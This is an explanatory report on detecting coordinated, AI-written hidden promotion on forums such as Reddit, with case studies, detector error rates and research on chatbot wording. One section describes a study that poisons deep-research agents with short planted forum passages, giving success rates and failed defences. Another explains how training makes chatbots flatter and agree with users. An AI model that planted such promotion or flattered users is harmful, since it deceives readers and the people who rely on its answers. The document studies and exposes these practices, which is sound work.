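# Detecting coordinated AI-generated promotion in online discussion forums

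## What coordinated AI-generated promotion is

Coordinated AI-generated promotion is hidden advertising on discussion forums in which one promoter uses several accounts to praise a product. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the comments, and every account poses as an ordinary user. On 8 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, posted about reading a stream of praise for the company's coding agent, Codex, in r/ClaudeCode. Gizmodo pointed out that this is a forum for a rival product. Altman assumed the comments were "all fake/bots", even though he knew that Codex's growth was real (Lake, 2025, *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*).

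A thread about a product can include both real customers and fake admirers. Telling them apart is hard partly because people use the word "fake" for several different things.

### Astroturfing, spam and disinformation

Astroturfing is the established term for making paid or organised support look like the spontaneous opinion of independent people. It plays on "grassroots", since AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator who received a flood of letters in 1985 opposing a planned tax rise on alcohol and remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf. They do not vouch for the story, and other accounts say the insurance industry was behind the letters.

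Scholars have never agreed on a definition of astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues collected 2,120 articles and conference papers on the subject, published between 1986 and mid-2022, and found only 41 that had the word in the title and dealt with nothing else. Some writers confine astroturfing to politics, while others include fake product reviews and click farms, where people click for pay. They agree that the intent is to make grassroots support look larger than it is. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021), a study of how pro-Russian comments affect readers, also lists the means used: websites, social bots (automated accounts) and "sock puppets", which are false identities that one person runs. Astroturfing does not require bots, since the letters to Bentsen came by post.

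A planted post is a forum post or comment that promotes something while hiding the author's interest in it. Coordinated promotion means planted posts from several accounts that serve one promoter. A developer who praises their own app once from an anonymous account has planted a post without coordinating anything. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses a related term, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, equates with astroturfing through fake accounts, pages and groups. The term matches coordinated promotion only loosely, because Meta's wording refers to a network of fake assets under one operator. Ten employees who praise their employer from genuine personal accounts would seem to fall outside it, although they mislead readers just as much about who is talking.

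Spam is unwanted, but readers can see who posted it. A company that pastes the same advertisement into forty threads under its own name wastes everyone's time, and no reader mistakes it for a customer. But a planted post may be on topic and even useful, and readers object only when they learn who wrote it.

Astroturfing differs from disinformation, which is false content. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, point out that the opinion in an astroturfed post need not be false, because the deception lies in faking the crowd that holds it. Methods that look for false claims therefore miss astroturfed posts whose content is true. For example, the comment "this app saves me two hours a week" may well be right about the app, but the user it describes is invented. Alloing and colleagues likewise do not count a politician who spreads a falsehood under their own name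 as astroturfing, but they do count a group that poses as one individual and posts something genuine.

Dawkins and colleagues treat evidence of AI authorship as an important signal that a crowd is inauthentic. That is reasonable for the campaigns they have in mind, in which an operator floods a political debate with machine-written posts. The signal is less reliable on a product forum, where genuine customers may also write with chatbots and a marketing agency can still hire people to write posts.

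### Three questions to keep apart

Readers of a suspicious comment can ask whether a language model wrote it, whether its author has an undisclosed interest, and whether several accounts are acting together. Wording is evidence about AI authorship, but it seldom reveals an undisclosed interest, which usually comes to light through a payment, a contract or an employer's name. Coordination is a relation between accounts, so a single comment can't show it. People who call a comment "a bot" tend to treat these three questions as one, although the answers can differ.

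| Case | AI-written? | Undisclosed interest? | Several accounts acting together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted fan | No | No | No |
| Non-native speaker who has a chatbot rewrite a comment | Yes | No | No |
| One paid human shill | No | Yes | No |
| Staff posing as customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Founder with a chatbot and one anonymous account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated promotional network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
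| Covert academic experiment | Yes | Yes, but with nothing to sell | Yes |

A programmer who likes a coding tool might draft a comment in shaky English and ask a chatbot to polish it. If the chatbot only corrects the grammar, the wording is still mostly the programmer's. If it rewrites every sentence, the result is AI-written text, meaning text whose wording comes mainly from a language model. Either way, the opinion is honest and nobody paid for it. Lake's article gives a real example from outside the forums. The nerve surgeon Vaikunthan Rajaratnam tuned ChatGPT to a personal tone and vocabulary and uses it to draft newsletters and academic pieces. Correctly flagging those texts as AI-written would not reveal whether there was a hidden interest behind them.

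A shill praises a product for pay while posing as a satisfied customer. Some companies have used their own employees as shills. In 2014 Bell Canada, a telecommunications company, encouraged employees to support the launch of its apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. According to Alloing and colleagues, the reviews described made-up experiences in emotional language, and the company had to pay a fine. They also cite Lifestyle Lift, a company that asked employees to open fake accounts and post favourable reviews. Both cases meet the definition of coordinated promotion, but they happened years before ChatGPT, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not have flagged the Bell reviews.

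A devoted fan who praises one keyboard in superlatives every day and argues with anyone who prefers another looks much like a shill. The only difference is that nobody pays the fan, which can't be seen in the posts. Groups of fans are even harder to judge because people who read the same threads drift towards the same opinions, as Altman conceded in the post about Codex.

For an automated network, the answer to all three questions is yes. 404 Media reported on a start-up whose bot-controlled accounts replied to people across Reddit. Its founder had a second business, Stealth Marketing, which promised to "turn Reddit into a steady stream of customers for your startup".

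AI-written comments from several accounts under one operator are not always promotion. In 2025 it emerged that researchers had run undisclosed AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debating opinions under strict civility rules. The researchers hid their purpose but were not promoting a product. Logan MacGregor, one of the forum's moderators, still told The Washington Post (2025) of feeling violated. An investigator who compared only wording and accounts could easily have mistaken the experiment for a marketing campaign.

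Alloing and colleagues classify cases by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the speakers are who they appear to be. Neither criterion concerns AI, and their examples show that a hidden sponsor and fake supporters can occur separately. Friends of Glass presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles. A public relations agency ran it for the manufacturers, but the citizens who joined were real. In another case, tweets from purported Amazon employees backed the company's campaign against a union. It was clear that the message was Amazon's, but not whether the speakers were really employees.

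Something like Friends of Glass can happen on a forum when a user reads a planted recommendation, believes it and repeats it elsewhere. The user writes their own words, has no hidden interest and acts alone, so the answer to all three questions is no, even though the opinion started in a marketing office.

### How a forum such as Reddit works

The praise for Codex, the start-up's bot-controlled accounts and the covert experiment all appeared on Reddit, a discussion site with about 121 million daily users in 2025. Members post and comment in subreddits, which are communities for one subject with names that begin with "r/". Users create the subreddits, and each community can set its own rules. *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of how subreddits deal with AI-generated content, lists Reddit among the platforms that declined to impose a single policy and left the matter to their users. An AI-generated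 comment that one subreddit allows can therefore be removed from another.

Any Reddit member can vote a post or comment up or down, once. The score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which make a score of 8. Posts with high scores rise to the top of the page and sink as they age, so a post from half an hour ago ranks above one from an hour ago with the same score. Votes are counted by account, and one person can hold many accounts, so the resulting order may not be the judgement of a community, as readers tend to assume. In 2005, Reddit's founders themselves created hundreds of fake users so that their new site would not look empty.

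Votes also affect the author's karma, a tally that reflects how other members have received an account's posts and comments. A suspicious reader can check little besides an account's karma, its age and its post history, which the profile page lists by default. Some subreddits turn away accounts that are too new or have too little karma, to keep out bots and spammers. These thresholds measure age and popularity, which are poor evidence that an account is independent. A moderator told 404 Media, as Mashable reported, that the suspected accounts have posting histories and natural-looking engagement, with brand mentions placed in busy threads. Redditors also distrust "karma farming", the practice of collecting votes just to raise the tally.

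Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and remove content that breaks them. Administrators, or admins, are company employees who enforce the rules that apply to the whole site. An earlier version of Reddit's sitewide rules told users to post "authentic content into communities where you have a personal interest" and banned content manipulation, which included spamming and vote manipulation. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, filed under a California law, shows that its terms did not define disinformation but did prohibit content manipulation. An admin can therefore remove planted praise without having to show that it is false.

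A moderator has the public record and the tools of one subreddit. Reddit's admins can also see technical data, such as the IP addresses from which accounts log in. The volunteer who first notices something odd in a thread can therefore seldom establish that two accounts belong to one person. Even so, 404 Media credits upvotes and volunteers who know their communities with making the site feel less vulnerable to AI spam.

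Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and entrepreneurs, has one common front page and no subreddits. The start-up investor Y Combinator runs it. Anyone can read it, but only registered users can post and vote.

### What the error rates mean

Anyone who searches a forum for AI-written or planted comments will get some cases wrong, and four measures describe how often. For example, suppose a language model wrote 4 of 20 comments and people wrote the other 16. A text detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a text is AI-written, flags 3 of the AI-written comments and 2 of the human ones.

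- The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, here 3 out of 4.
- The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, here 2 out of 16.
- The base rate is the share of all the comments examined that really are of the kind sought, here 4 out of 20.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are of the kind sought, here 3 out of 5.

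Precision is the share of flagged comments that are AI-written, which is what a moderator reviewing those comments needs to know. It depends on the detector's true and false positive rates and on the base rate, the share of all comments on the forum that are AI-written. If the detector's two rates stay the same, its precision will be lower on a forum where AI-written comments are rarer.

All four figures also depend on what the detector is meant to find. Suppose that two of the three AI-written comments it caught came from non-native speakers and the third from a promoter. Its precision is then 3 out of 5 for AI-written text but only 1 out of 5 for planted posts. Suppose also that a paid shill typed one of the 14 human comments it left alone. That result is correct if the detector is meant to find AI-written text, but a miss if it is meant to find planted posts.

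## Why companies plant forum posts, and what a campaign looks like

The number of planted posts on a forum depends partly on what promoters stand to gain there. The older reason to plant posts is to reach shoppers. Many people type a product's name into Google and add the word "reddit". In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh describes this habit as a bet that a stranger on a forum has no reason to lie about a product such as a kitchen knife. Reddit says roughly 40 percent of its discussions are commercial in nature, according to The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* A planted post can therefore reach people who are close to buying something and who trust it more than they would an advertisement.

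A newer reason to plant forum posts is to influence the answers of chatbots and AI search. When someone asks a chatbot which knife to buy, it may search the web, draw on a few of the pages it finds and cite them. Marketers use the terms answer-engine optimisation (AEO) and generative engine optimisation (GEO) for shaping web content so that these tools mention a product. Older search marketing depended on links, which moderators could look for. The Verge reports that some search specialists now think mentioning the brand is enough, so a planted comment may not contain a link.

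### Forum threads in chatbot answers

Reddit licenses its posts to AI companies. It made a deal with Google in February 2024, for a reported $60 million a year, and one with OpenAI that May, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Reddit soon became one of the sources that chatbots cite most. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that Profound, a marketing platform, counted more than a billion citations from ten AI services in the autumn of 2025, and only YouTube ranked ahead of Reddit.

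That position weakened abruptly in August 2026. Reddit's average share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August to 0.52% by the middle of August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch, which collected the figures, did not know why and could not rule out a fault in its own data. A second tracking firm, OtterlyAI, recorded almost the same fall, from 4.01% to 0.44%, so a fault at Promptwatch is unlikely to explain the drop. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited Reddit only 11% less often than before. A campaign aimed at ChatGPT probably lost much of its value that month, while one aimed at Google lost less.

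OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking what chatbots cite, also ran its own campaign, making this one of the few cases in which the promoter is known. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how the company set up four subreddits and posted near-identical content in them for 60 days. It used bots to add different mixes of votes and comments to three of the four. By the end, its subreddits ranked sixth for AI citations against 126 established ones. Reddit banned all four for content manipulation around 22 June 2026. AI services kept citing the banned threads, less and less often, and stopped after 8 August.

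The experiment is weak as a measurement. It tested each mixture of votes and comments in only one forum, and Tousseyn gives the total citations as 474 in one place and 3,740 in another. The company also sells advice on this subject. Its admission is more useful than its numbers, because the company had nothing to gain by admitting it used bots, and because the admission confirms that a ban does not immediately remove planted material from chatbot answers.

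### The Cornell poisoning study

The Cornell Tech paper *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) describes a controlled test of how far a short forum comment can alter the recommendations of deep-research agents. These AI systems split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. The searches kept leading to the same pages, so running many of them diluted any one bad page less than expected.

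The researchers asked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch and cancelling a Comcast subscription. Between 17 and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can write, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and more than half of those came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. Someone who comments on such a page can therefore influence the answers to several related questions without knowing how people will phrase them.

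The researchers wrote software that sat between the agent and the search engine, and they posted nothing on Reddit. Whenever a search returned the page they had chosen, the software added a short passage praising an invented product before the agent read the result. In one run, they attached a single sentence about a fictitious Mexican restaurant to a search result from r/austinfood. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended, among several real ones, and cited Reddit.

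They tried this with one page per topic, with every page from one subreddit, and with complete Reddit threads in place of search results.

| What the researchers altered | Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, about 13 words | Agent received the planted text | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| | Report named the product (all reports) | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| | Report named the product (only where the agent received the text) | 51% | 49% | 38% |
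| Every page from one subreddit, about 13 words | Agent received the planted text | 67% | 90% | 86% |
| | Report named the product (all reports) | 41% | 51% | 20% |
| | Report named the product (only where the agent received the text) | 61% | 57% | 23% |
| Three full threads, about 130 words each | Agent received the planted text | 36% | 76% | 62% |
| | Report named the product (all reports) | 19% | 31% | 18% |
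| | Report named the product (only where the agent received the text) | 53% | 41% | 30% |

The paper's abstract gives a retrieval rate of 57 to 76% of runs and a citation rate of 38 to 51% of reports. The detailed results show that the citation rate counts only runs where the agent had received the planted text; across all reports, 22 to 37% named the product. The abstract also attributes a range of 30 to 53% to poisoning an entire subreddit, but those figures come from the test with full threads.

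The thirteen planted words made up about a third of the text that reached the agents, because Reddit blocks simple automated downloads and the agents read only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The test also assumed that the search engine would choose the planted comment for its snippet, which it may well not do in a long thread. The tests with full threads avoid this assumption. In those, the planted passage made up at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, and the product still appeared in 18 to 31% of reports.

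The result may also not carry over fully to products that people use. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports, and stronger models may judge sources better. Testing commercial agents would have required planting text on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical, so they counted the agents' citations instead. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but OpenAI's Deep Research cited only three such pages in 176 reports. The researchers also did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

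The kind of product also mattered. OmniThink, STORM and Co-STORM passed on an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100% of the runs in which they received it, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treats unknown coins more sceptically. They later wrote 460 questions based on real posts from forums about supplements and similar substances, many without regulatory approval, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound. It did so in 46 reports (10%).

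None of the defences they tried was effective without a substantial drawback. Blocking eight user-written sites keeps out comments planted there, but it also removes genuine first-hand accounts. With those sites blocked, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, a smaller loss than the abstract's description of degraded reports suggests, but the researchers argue that such a score barely reflects first-hand accounts. Asking a language model to vet every user-written snippet would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and vetting every page would add 33 to 61%. They estimated these increases but did not report how many planted passages the vetting would catch.

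They tested filters that need less computation, including the AI-text detector Binoculars, which look for text that a language model finds unpredictable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored between 0.62 and 0.68 at separating 300 altered snippets from 300 ordinary ones. The altered snippets were more predictable than the ordinary ones, so a filter that removed unpredictable text would have discarded real people's comments and kept the advertisements. Inspecting the finished report did not help either, because a poisoned report differed from the clean one on the same question by little more than a recommendation.

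### The market in accounts, comments and votes

Sellers openly advertise the votes, comments, posts and accounts used in such campaigns. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) records prices from 2 November 2026, well after ChatGPT's citations of Reddit had collapsed. One seller asked two cents for an upvote, 20 cents for a comment from an "aged" account and $15 for a post from an account with at least 500 karma. It also sold downvotes to push down a competitor's post. Another shop offered new accounts for about nine cents and accounts from 2022 for about 56 cents.

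Agencies charge far more. According to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*, one agency starts at $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or $25 to $71 each.

The trade in planted posts predates AEO. Novaknown recounts that in 2017 Jay McGregor, a Forbes journalist, paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up Reddit. Automated replies followed in 2024 with services such as ReplyGuy, which shares a founder with Stealth Marketing. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* quotes ReplyGuy's sales copy, which promised that many of the responses would "get lots of upvotes". Later firms sell AI agents that do more of the work. Wilkins's *Horrendous New Startup Uses AI Agents to Flood Reddit With Posts* describes a public demonstration by one of them, Astral, and PPC Land quotes another, RedRover, on its "army of agents publishing blog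 content and reddit posts".

These pages show that people offer the service at prices that would deter few buyers. Account age and karma are also for sale, so moderators can rely on them less when checking accounts. But the pages do not prove that sellers deliver, that the votes survive Reddit's checks or that any particular brand bought them. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate, and customers who pay for fake votes are in a poor position to complain. Google's John Mueller, quoted by PPC Land, considered urgent sales pitches for new acronyms such as AEO a likely sign of spam and scams. Even the agency's "brand mentions" might come from accounts that disclose their affiliation.

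### The UI Bakery posts

UI Bakery is a tool companies use to build software for their own staff. In early 2026, GreenFlux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* examined the previous month's most popular Reddit posts that mentioned the tool. The posts were spread over several subreddits, so a moderator of any one of them might have seen only a single unremarkable recommendation.

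The accounts were usually three to six months old and had roughly 500 to 2,000 karma when they posted about UI Bakery. Before that, they had published a few popular, low-effort posts, mostly cat pictures and British memes. The top five posts all came from accounts like this, and the blogger found more such accounts, some of which had already been banned.

The texts also resembled one another. Each told a story in five parts:

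- The writer keeps running into some frustration at work.
- The stakes rise, for instance because colleagues without technical training need access to live data.
- A better-known rival turns out not to suit the job.
- The writer discovers UI Bakery, in the longest and most concrete part of the post.
- A question invites readers to describe how they handle the same problem.

ChatGPT produced this five-part analysis, as the blogger discloses, and the blogger wrote the rest of the article without AI. This weakens the analysis as evidence, because the blogger asked ChatGPT for further patterns in posts that already looked suspicious, and a language model will readily find a common outline in any small set of similar texts. The verdict that the structure is "too consistent to be coincidence" also came from ChatGPT. Nobody compared the posts with genuine recommendations of Retool or Appsmith, two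 rival tools. A real customer who has changed tools would also begin with the problem, mention what failed and end with what worked.

The account histories are better evidence, since the blogger read them directly and published screenshots, but they also lack a comparison. Many new members start by posting cat pictures, partly to get past karma thresholds. The pattern would be strong evidence of coordination if the most popular posts about Retool came mostly from old accounts with long technical histories, but it would mean little if they came from similar accounts. The resemblance makes coordination likely but doesn't prove it. It is much weaker evidence of AI authorship, despite the word "agentic" in the title, because one freelancer with a template could have written every post.

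It is unknown who ordered the posts. GreenFlux Blog explicitly does not accuse the company and suggests that a contractor or junior employee may have acted alone. The blogger thinks the campaign is working because enough posts remain online for chatbots to pick up, but did not check whether any chatbot had started recommending UI Bakery.

### The peptide app thread

The moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced that "companies are using us for AEO" when they restricted new peptide posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and vendors sell many of them for weight loss or muscle growth with little or no testing in humans.

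In the pattern one moderator described to reporters, an account asks a broad question on which every member has an opinion, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Many real members reply, the thread rises, and brand names then appear among the replies as if by chance. The accounts involved have often posted on unrelated topics beforehand, which marketers call "warming up". PPC Land reports that some campaigns also pay real people to post.

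In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator describes a thread that follows this outline closely. The opening post, titled "LDL Still High on Reta + low carb diet", read as a health question about LDL, a form of cholesterol, from someone taking retatrutide ("Reta"), an experimental weight-loss drug. Then came replies that the moderator believed were staged, and a link to PepPal, an app for tracking peptide doses, appeared only later.

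The order of events makes such a thread hard to catch. A moderator who looked at it in the first hour would have found an on-topic question and no reason to remove it. The promotional link appeared only after the discussion looked established. The title also resembles something a worried patient might type into a chatbot, which would fit a post aimed at chatbots and a post by a real patient equally well.

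The moderator's judgement deserves some weight, because moderators read hundreds of such threads and know how their members talk, but it could be wrong. A real patient may have asked the question, and an enthusiastic user or the app's developer may have added the link independently. In that case, at most one post was planted and there was no coordinated promotion. Nothing in the thread shows who ordered the posts, if anyone did, or whether a language model wrote them. The moderators also worried about punishing people who post in good faith.

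### Traces and their innocent explanations

An outsider can verify dates more easily than style. Stanley (2026), in *The sloppification of peptides*, looked at CompoundTalk, a discussion site about peptide vendors, and concluded that every post in its vendor threads was AI-written. Stanley had the chatbot Claude analyze the site, and it found exactly five posts in every thread, 985 threads dated before the site's web address was registered, and a tenth of posts older than their authors' accounts. Although an AI model did this analysis, it was mostly counting and comparing dates, which anyone can repeat. The site's instructions to automated visitors explicitly welcome programs that collect text for language models, which suggests that human readers were not its main audience.

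Individual accounts can also show signs of promotion. When someone in a skincare forum asked about a particular spray, a user called Primary-Taro4254 recommended a rival one from Honeydew Labs, giving its exact concentration and citing a professional endorsement. The account had praised the Honeydew spray in other threads, some about unrelated products. The Verge could not establish whether the account belonged to the company, a marketing firm or an automated spammer. Moderators of the music forum r/indieheads found four accounts that discussed only artists on particular record labels, and believed the labels ran them.

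Every one of these traces can also come from an honest user.

| Kind of trace | What an observer sees | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Several accounts tell the same story, from a frustration through a failed rival to the product | UI Bakery posts | People who switch products usually explain why, and members imitate posts that did well |
| Wording | A casual comment gives the exact brand name and the product's credentials | Honeydew Labs comment | A careful buyer copies the details from the label to be helpful |
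| Wording | The post ends by asking how others handle the problem | UI Bakery posts | Forums reward questions, and a chatbot may add one when it polishes an honest post |
| Account | A young account collects karma with easy posts, then praises a product | UI Bakery posts | A new member needs karma before some subreddits will accept a post |
| Account | A few accounts supply much of a brand's praise | Knife forums that Vijeh analysed | Enthusiasts talk most, and these accounts' histories looked as ordinary as those of a comparison group |
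| Account | The account discusses one company's products and nothing else | r/indieheads | A fan keeps a separate account for one hobby |
| Timing | Several accounts recommend the same product within a month | UI Bakery posts | A new version, a discount or a rival's price rise sets off a real wave of interest |
| Timing | A product link appears after the discussion is under way | Peptide app thread | Someone asks for the link, or a late reader knows a useful app |
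| Timing | Posts carry dates earlier than their authors' accounts | CompoundTalk | The forum moved from an older site and the transfer garbled the dates |
| Votes | A broad, thin question rises far above better posts | r/Biohackers threads | Everyone has an opinion on it, or a popular site linked to it |
| Votes | Praise for one brand climbs while comments about its rivals sink | Sellers' offers of upvotes and downvotes | Most members really do prefer that brand |

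## Flattery and other wording that marks AI-written comments

Readers usually react to a comment's wording before they look at the account behind it. A reply that congratulates someone on an ordinary question about kettles strikes many people as the work of a chatbot. Chatbots do tend towards sycophantic phrasing, which flatters or agrees with the person addressed more than the content warrants. Polite people write that way too, so the usefulness of such phrasing as a sign of AI writing depends on how much more often it appears in AI-written comments than in human ones.

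### Why chatbots flatter

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human judgements, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to flattery even if nobody asks for it. If people pick the agreeable answer slightly more often than an equally correct but blunt one, the reward model gives agreement a higher score and the chatbot learns to agree, sometimes even when the user is wrong.

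This habit can carry over into forum comments. Someone who wants a chatbot to draft a reply will normally paste in the post, and the chatbot tends to find merit in it, much as it does with what a user writes. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in r/politics in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They compared 6.9 million posts and comments from the months around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the same months a year earlier. They estimated each comment's political leaning from its vocabulary and each author's usual leaning from older comments. The comments they rated as probably AI-assisted leaned towards the position of the post they answered, relative to the author's usual position. For example, a conservative using a chatbot to reply to a liberal post would sound a little more liberal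 than usual.

The weak part of the study is how it rated comments as AI-assisted. Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, so the label covers the same share of comments however many people used ChatGPT. The average comment had 34 words, and the detector gave it only a 28.6% probability of being human, although nine of the twelve months studied came before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues reply that errors on single comments average out over millions, which is true of random errors. But a comment that simply agrees with a post may also be more predictable than an original objection, and the low-scoring comments were more predictable. The detector could therefore have put agreeable human comments in the AI-assisted group. The result fits the theory of sycophancy but is not strong evidence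 for it.

### What the phrasing looks like

These invented examples, all replies to someone who wants a quiet keyboard for a shared office, show four habits that readers associate with chatbots:

- **Praise for the asker:** "Great question, and smart of you to think about your coworkers first."
- **A restated question:** "So you need something quiet that still feels good to type on."
- **A tidy contrast:** "It's not just a keyboard, it's the tool you touch all day."
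- **A closing invitation:** "What has everyone else settled on? Would love to hear your setups!"

None of these sentences promotes anything. A comment can flatter the person who asked without planting praise for a product, and the reverse is also possible.

Of the four habits, praise has the best support, from a study of Reddit described below. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language web pages in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, and found that the tidy contrast "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled in frequency since 2023. It still appeared only 2.4 times per 10,000 words, so most AI-written comments of ordinary length probably lack it. Neither study counted restated questions or closing invitations, and the evidence for those two is mostly readers' impressions.

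Readers still act on such impressions. In a Hacker News thread about *The Uncanny Valley and the Rising Power of Anti-AI Sentiment* (posted by jcbritton, 2026), one user guessed that 30% of the posts and comments in Reddit's computer-hardware threads were AI-generated spam. This user downvotes and reports any post that contains em dashes or ends with "thoughts?"

### AI-written comments on Reddit, 2022 to 2024

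In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) made the first large-scale study of where AI-written text appears on Reddit and how members respond to it. They chose 51 subreddits by hand from the 1,000 with the most subscribers and sorted them into five types. They then collected about 4.1 million posts and 38.1 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024 and ran them through Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that relies on how predictable the wording is to a language model.

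To be cautious, the researchers counted a text as AI-written only if the detector gave it at least a 0.99 probability of being so. They also excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 190 English words, because detectors do worse on short texts. That left 9 million comments, about a quarter of the total, and 2.1 million posts, about half.

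By this measure, AI-written text was rare on Reddit as a whole but peaked in particular places. La Cava and colleagues also used software trained on Reddit comments to score each text for six social signals. The signal closest to flattery is "status", which means expressing appreciation, gratitude or admiration to someone. "Support" means emotional or practical help, and "similarity" means pointing to shared interests or experiences.

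| Type of subreddit | Highest AI share, comments (one month) | Highest AI share, posts (one quarter) | Stronger in AI-written comments | Stronger in human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking (13) | 6.33%, r/askscience, July 2023 | 6.00%, r/CryptoCurrency, Q3 2023 | Status, support | Knowledge, similarity |
| Social support (18) | 7.69%, r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 | 4.16%, r/tifu, Q2 2024 | Status, support | Knowledge, similarity |
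| Discussion (5) | 1.28%, r/politics, September 2023 | 3.45%, r/changemyview, Q3 2024 | Status, knowledge | Support, conflict, similarity |
| Identity (10) | 8.46%, r/teenagers, February 2023 | 7.53%, r/socialism, Q4 2022 | Status | Knowledge, fun, conflict, similarity |
| Chit-chat (5) | 3.13%, r/funny, May 2023 | 3.30%, r/CasualConversation, Q3 2024 | Status, support | Knowledge, similarity |

Status was the only signal stronger in the AI-written comments of all five types. Similarity was stronger in human comments everywhere, which suggests that people answer strangers by mentioning something they have in common. Support was less consistent, as human comments showed more of it in the discussion subreddits, where people back those who already agree with them. AI-written posts were less admiring than AI-written comments, perhaps because a post isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

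The highest peaks may be misleading. The abstract's "up to 9%" refers to r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging comments before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues found that those early comments were poor, repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers pasting the same line repeatedly could also explain them, because repetition is easy for a language model to predict. The highest peak for posts, in r/socialism, falls in a quarter when ChatGPT was available for only one month. Two more peaks date from July 2023, when many subreddits were restricting posts in protest at Reddit's new charges for data access. A subreddit with fewer human comments would show a higher AI share even if the number of AI-written comments stayed the same.

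A small group of accounts produced the comments flagged as AI-written. Averaged over the subreddit types, at most about 2% of users with more than one comment had any flagged in a given month, and flagged comments made up between 10 and 40% of what those users wrote. This pattern could come from habitual chatbot users or from people whose natural style repeatedly triggers the detector. The figures count accounts rather than people, so one operator could have run several of them.

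La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI-written and human comments within the same subreddit and month, in the 102 cases with at least 50 comments of each kind. They found no consistent difference in 76 cases. The AI-written comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one, r/worldnews in June 2023. Ten of those 25 cases came from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size was 0.28. This means that in random pairs of one AI-written and one human comment, the share in which the AI-written comment scored higher would be 28 percentage points larger than the share in which it scored lower.

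The result for comments did not extend to posts. Among the quarterly comparisons in which post scores differed consistently, AI-written posts scored lower in eight and higher in six. The cases where AI-written comments scored higher also include months in r/teenagers from as early as April 2022, before ChatGPT, so people may have written some of the popular comments labelled as AI-written. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity. They also could not separate genuine upvotes from bought ones. The safest reading is that AI wording did not usually lower a comment's score.

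These results describe texts that one detector picked out. If the detector missed an AI-written comment in a plain style, that comment counted as human, which could make AI writing look more distinctive than it is. The 250-token minimum also excludes most of the comments that matter for hidden advertising, such as the thirteen-word recommendations that Zhang and colleagues tested on research agents. La Cava and colleagues measured AI-written text and did not look for promotion.

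### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled it. They cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, who used a different kind of detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-written.

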